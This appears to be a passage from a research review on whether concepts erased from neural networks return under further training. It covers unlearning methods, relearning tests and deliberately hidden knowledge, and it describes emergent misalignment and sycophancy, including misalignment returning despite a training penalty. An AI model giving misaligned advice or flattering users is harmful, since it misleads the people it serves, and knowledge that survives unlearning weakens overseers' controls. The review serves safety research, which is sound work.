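Related behaviours are not always this entangled. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separated sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattering praise in three models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement, at either of two strengths, increased that behaviour without affecting the other two. The study added directions instead of deleting them, so it does not show that a projection would be equally selective. It does show that behaviours people group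 under one name, such as "sycophancy", can have directions distinct enough to control separately.

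## Does an erased concept come back when training continues?

Most of the tests so far did not change the network's weights after the deletion. But anyone who has an open model's weights can train it further, and developers routinely do this with their own models. For most of the erasure methods researchers have tested, further training can bring back much of what the method removed.

### Why a little training can be enough

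A projection leaves the weights unchanged, so removing it restores the concept immediately. Even if the projection stays in place, neurons before it may still compute the concept. The projection removes only their effect along the deleted direction, and further training can give them output weights along a different direction.

Edits to the weights often have the same weakness. A network usually needs several weights in sequence to compute a concept and express it in the output. Disabling one of them suppresses the output but leaves the others intact. In Samanta and colleagues' small network, restoring a single constant undid much of the suppression.

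Suppose a network multiplies its input by b and then by a, and should output the input unchanged, so that ab = 1. Training on squared error changes each weight in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error:

a ← a + 0.1b(1 − ab)

b ← b + 0.1a(1 − ab)

If an edit sets weight a to 0 but leaves weight b at 1, the product ab passes 0.8 after 11 steps of training. A new network that starts with both weights at 0.01 needs 55 steps, because each weight is too small to make the other grow quickly. Before this training, both networks output almost zero, so tests of their behaviour would have given them the same result.

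### Relearning or recovery?

Any sufficiently large model can learn a concept from examples, whether or not it had the concept before. Knowledge survived erasure if the model relearns the concept faster than a control model that never had it and gets the same further training. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that without a reliable baseline, we can't tell from the number of training steps whether the information was hidden or removed.

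An early experiment lacks this control. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) zeroed the half of DistilBERT's neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. The model's F1 score for recognising names in text fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two rounds of retraining brought it back to 0.915, with the concept now in earlier layers. But the retraining used labelled names, so some of the recovery may have been ordinary learning.

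In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, called the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A model that started from random weights and copied the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. They found the same pattern with multiplication and division. Since all the models behaved alike before the Korean training, the difference must have come from what remained in their weights.

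The experiment also suggests a remedy: suppressing the concept and then training a fresh network to copy the resulting model. Lee and colleagues reduce the computation needed by partly randomising the old weights instead of starting over. At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also slowed relearning on Gemma 2 2B, a more realistic case, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88 per cent on average. Some other methods had a similar trade-off.

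In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in tokens for models with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They removed biology from one model with RMU, which trains a model so that text on the unwanted subject pushes its states in a random direction. This model then needed 13 million tokens of biology text to reach the level of an ordinary model. Models trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, or 92 million if neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry were also left out.

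Their own method also needed 92 million. It reserves some neurons and attention heads for biology during training and zeroes them at the end, much as Fraser and Wielopolski reserved a coordinate for red. Text labelled as biology updates only the reserved parts, and the network runs without those parts on text labelled as something else. This slowed learning of other subjects by 6 per cent.

The size of the gap depends on how thoroughly the control avoided the concept. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a similar test on medical text with models of 1.8 billion parameters. The RMU model relearned with a thirteenth as many tokens as a model trained without individual medical tokens, and two thirds as many as a model trained without whole medical documents. Removing documents presumably leaves scattered medical passages in the rest, so the document-filtered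 control had already learned some medicine. The paper also finds that RMU's disadvantage grows with model size.

### Making a small network forget a clause

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* uses two-layer networks in which researchers can see what the weights still contain, rather than having to infer it as they do in a large model. Each network learned to answer yes if at least one of several clauses held, where a clause holds when every input in a particular set is true. Each clause stands for a concept, and the first-layer weights show which neurons detect it.

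The researchers made the networks forget one or two clauses in three ways. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the target clause. The task-vector method trains a copy to do better on it, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network on the old one's outputs for data without the target clause. None of these methods deletes a subspace, but they show how further training affects what an edit leaves behind.

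The researchers then trained each network for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) on the target clause alone, on the other clauses alone, or on all of them. They counted a clause as recovered once the network detected it in 80 per cent of the cases where it held. The table shows the median number of epochs to recovery, with the share of runs that recovered in brackets.

| Erasure method | Further training on | Clauses with separate inputs | Clauses that share inputs |
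|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | target | 7 (100%) | 6 (100%) |
| Gradient ascent | other clauses | 37 (46%) | 25 (83%) |
| Gradient ascent | all | 9 (100%) | 8 (100%) |
| Task vector | target | 10 (100%) | 5 (100%) |
| Task vector | other clauses | 14 (83%) | 6 (100%) |
| Task vector | all | 10 (100%) | 6 (100%) |
| Distillation | target | 17 (100%) | 14 (100%) |
| Distillation | other clauses | – (0%) | 59 (6%) |
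| Distillation | all | – (0%) | – (0%) |

The distilled network started from random weights and never trained on the target, so it comes close to a control that never had the concept. With separate inputs, it took 17 epochs to learn the target from examples, compared with 7 and 10 for the edited networks. The edited networks also often recovered the target without training on it, which is the clearest sign that some knowledge of it survived.

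This happened because gradient ascent and task vectors had barely changed the weight pattern that encodes the target, with a cosine distance of at most 0.017 from the original, whereas the distilled network's pattern was roughly at right angles to the original. The researchers also measured how much of the later weight change lay along the line between the erased and the original weights. After task-vector erasure, this share averaged between 0.91 and 1.00. Random drift would give about 0.3 to 0.4 for clauses of four to eight inputs, so the training was largely reversing the edit.

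The 80 per cent threshold has a weakness: a network that had become more likely to answer yes to anything would also pass it. But if that were the whole explanation, the distilled networks should also have passed when trained on the other clauses, and they almost never did. More surprisingly, they also failed to learn the target from the full data. The paper suggests that their new encoding had little room for another clause.

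### Forgotten facts return together

Deeb and Roger looked for the same effect in Llama 3 8B. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. The facts had to be independent. Learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, does not help the model predict the year Pac-Man came out. If the facts left out of retraining return, they must still have been in the weights.

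Erased facts that the model had learned in its original training came back when training continued. With all three erasure methods, the edited model's score recovered to at least 88 per cent of the unedited model's score after the same training. This figure slightly overstates recovery because each question offered four answers, so guessing would get about a quarter right. If the unedited model scored 60 per cent, guessing would count as 42 per cent recovery, but it can't explain a rate as high as 88 per cent.

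Deeb and Roger also tested a model that had never learned the facts, using invented names with random birth years. After training on some of them, the model reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When they first taught a model the birth years and then erased them, RMU again left most of them recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35 per cent. They suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are less deeply embedded and easier to remove. Tests on invented facts may therefore make an erasure method look more robust than it is on the knowledge people want to remove.

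In another experiment, Deeb and Roger hid the knowledge on purpose. They trained the first half of the network's layers on the birthdays, froze that half, and trained only the second half to forget them. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays dropped from 98 to 35 per cent, but training on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83 per cent. A deletion that blocks a concept late in the network similarly leaves the concept in earlier layers. This retraining test can still miss hidden knowledge, and Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model.

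An erased concept can come back even when the new training data is unrelated to it. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore performance after two erasure methods. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the training sentences matters more than their subject. They made a Llama 2 model forget ten fictitious authors, then trained it either on other questions about the same authors or on questions asking for the names of different authors. The second set was worded like the test questions but contained none of the answers, and it restored the forgotten names more reliably with every erasure method they tried.

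Earlier work had concluded that related subject matter was the main cause of recovery. Yoon and colleagues attribute much of that result to the sets of related text being larger, which meant more training. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and compared the highest recovery, most of the difference disappeared. In one benchmark about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored the erased knowledge about as well as passages about the character. A recovery test that uses only text on the erased subject could therefore miss recovery that other text would cause. They also found that rewording the forget set in many ways before erasure made recovery harder.

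### Editing the weights that write a concept

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method, PISCES, tries to remove the knowledge where the model stores it. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active the neuron is. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to split these vectors into features and picks out the features that promote or suppress words related to the concept. It then reverses those features in the neurons that carry them most strongly and writes the edited vectors back into the model. This is a stronger edit than deleting a subspace by projection, which would only reduce the features to zero.

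The researchers erased eleven concepts, including golf, guns and Harry Potter, and compared PISCES with four other methods. MEMIT and AlphaEdit change individual facts, while ELM and RMU fine-tune the model. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's. "Neighbours" means questions about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. For the last column, the researchers trained each model on text about the concept, after filtering out the answers to the test questions.

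| Model and method | Erased concept | Neighbours | MMLU | Concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
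| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

Before retraining, PISCES and RMU score nearly the same on Llama. After retraining, the RMU model regains almost all of the erased knowledge, while the PISCES model regains about two thirds. On Gemma, MEMIT resists retraining as well as PISCES does, but it also destroys much of the model's other knowledge. A badly damaged model may be slow to relearn anything, so resistance to relearning means little without the columns for neighbours and MMLU.

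Much of an erased concept can still return after PISCES. On Gemma, accuracy on golf was 3.8 per cent of its original level after erasure and 76.9 per cent after retraining. The study has no comparison with a model that never knew about golf, so part of this rise could come from the retraining text making answers easier to guess. How well PISCES erases a concept also depends on whether the autoencoder has a feature for it. For uranium, the autoencoder had only general nuclear features, and 36.8 per cent of the original accuracy remained after the edit. PISCES edits only the MLP layers, and some of the remaining knowledge is probably stored elsewhere. Suslik and colleagues' later success with editing the token vectors as well, described in the opening section, supports this.

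### Deleting directions while a model learns

Developers can try to stop a model from learning a concept instead of removing it afterwards. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) projects unwanted directions out of the hidden states during further training. For an unwanted direction with unit vector u, the projection is P = I − uuᵀ, and the later layers receive Px instead of the hidden state x. The gradient flowing back to x also passes through P, so it has no component along u, and writing the concept along u at that layer does not reduce the loss. Training must then reduce the loss through another solution, if the task has one.

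The projection leaves the error signal unchanged in every other direction. If the unwanted concept is useful for the task, training can still encode it along a different direction, in a nonlinear form, or at a layer without a projection. The refitted profession classifier showed that new training readily uses the information a deletion leaves behind.

A related method shows both the benefit and the limit. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tackle emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as giving wrong financial advice, starts to behave badly in general. They first let this happen to a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found the autoencoder features whose activity had changed most. They kept those that could cause the bad behaviour in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. Then they trained the original again with a penalty on these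 features. For a feature z that promotes misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, z_new − z_original)²

It is zero unless training pushes the feature above its level in the original model, so the model can still use the feature normally. A projection would remove the feature altogether.

The penalty cut general misalignment by 93 per cent on average across six kinds of bad advice or insecure code. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14 per cent. The test is demanding because the model had to learn the bad behaviour without generalising from it. The method also needs a misaligned copy of the model to find the features, and the original model has to run alongside the new one throughout training.

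When training continued for much longer, the misalignment came back despite the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report evidence that it returned through other features or layers, and changes to the method restored only part of the protection.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines where a concept goes when training acts against it. In one experiment, a vision model learned to tell water birds from land birds using photographs in which the background always matched the bird. Projecting out the background's direction, or removing it with LEACE, could leave information about the background in the covariance of the states, where a quadratic probe could read it, as in the four-cluster example. In other runs, the concept moved to a new direction or disappeared from the layer.

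Fel and colleagues mostly wanted to change what models did with a concept, for example to stop a model from preferring answers because they agree with the user. In most of their settings, which included language models with up to 32 billion parameters, a newly trained linear probe could still find the concept. This is an advantage for their purpose because developers can keep monitoring the concept, though it would be a failure if the aim were to remove it.
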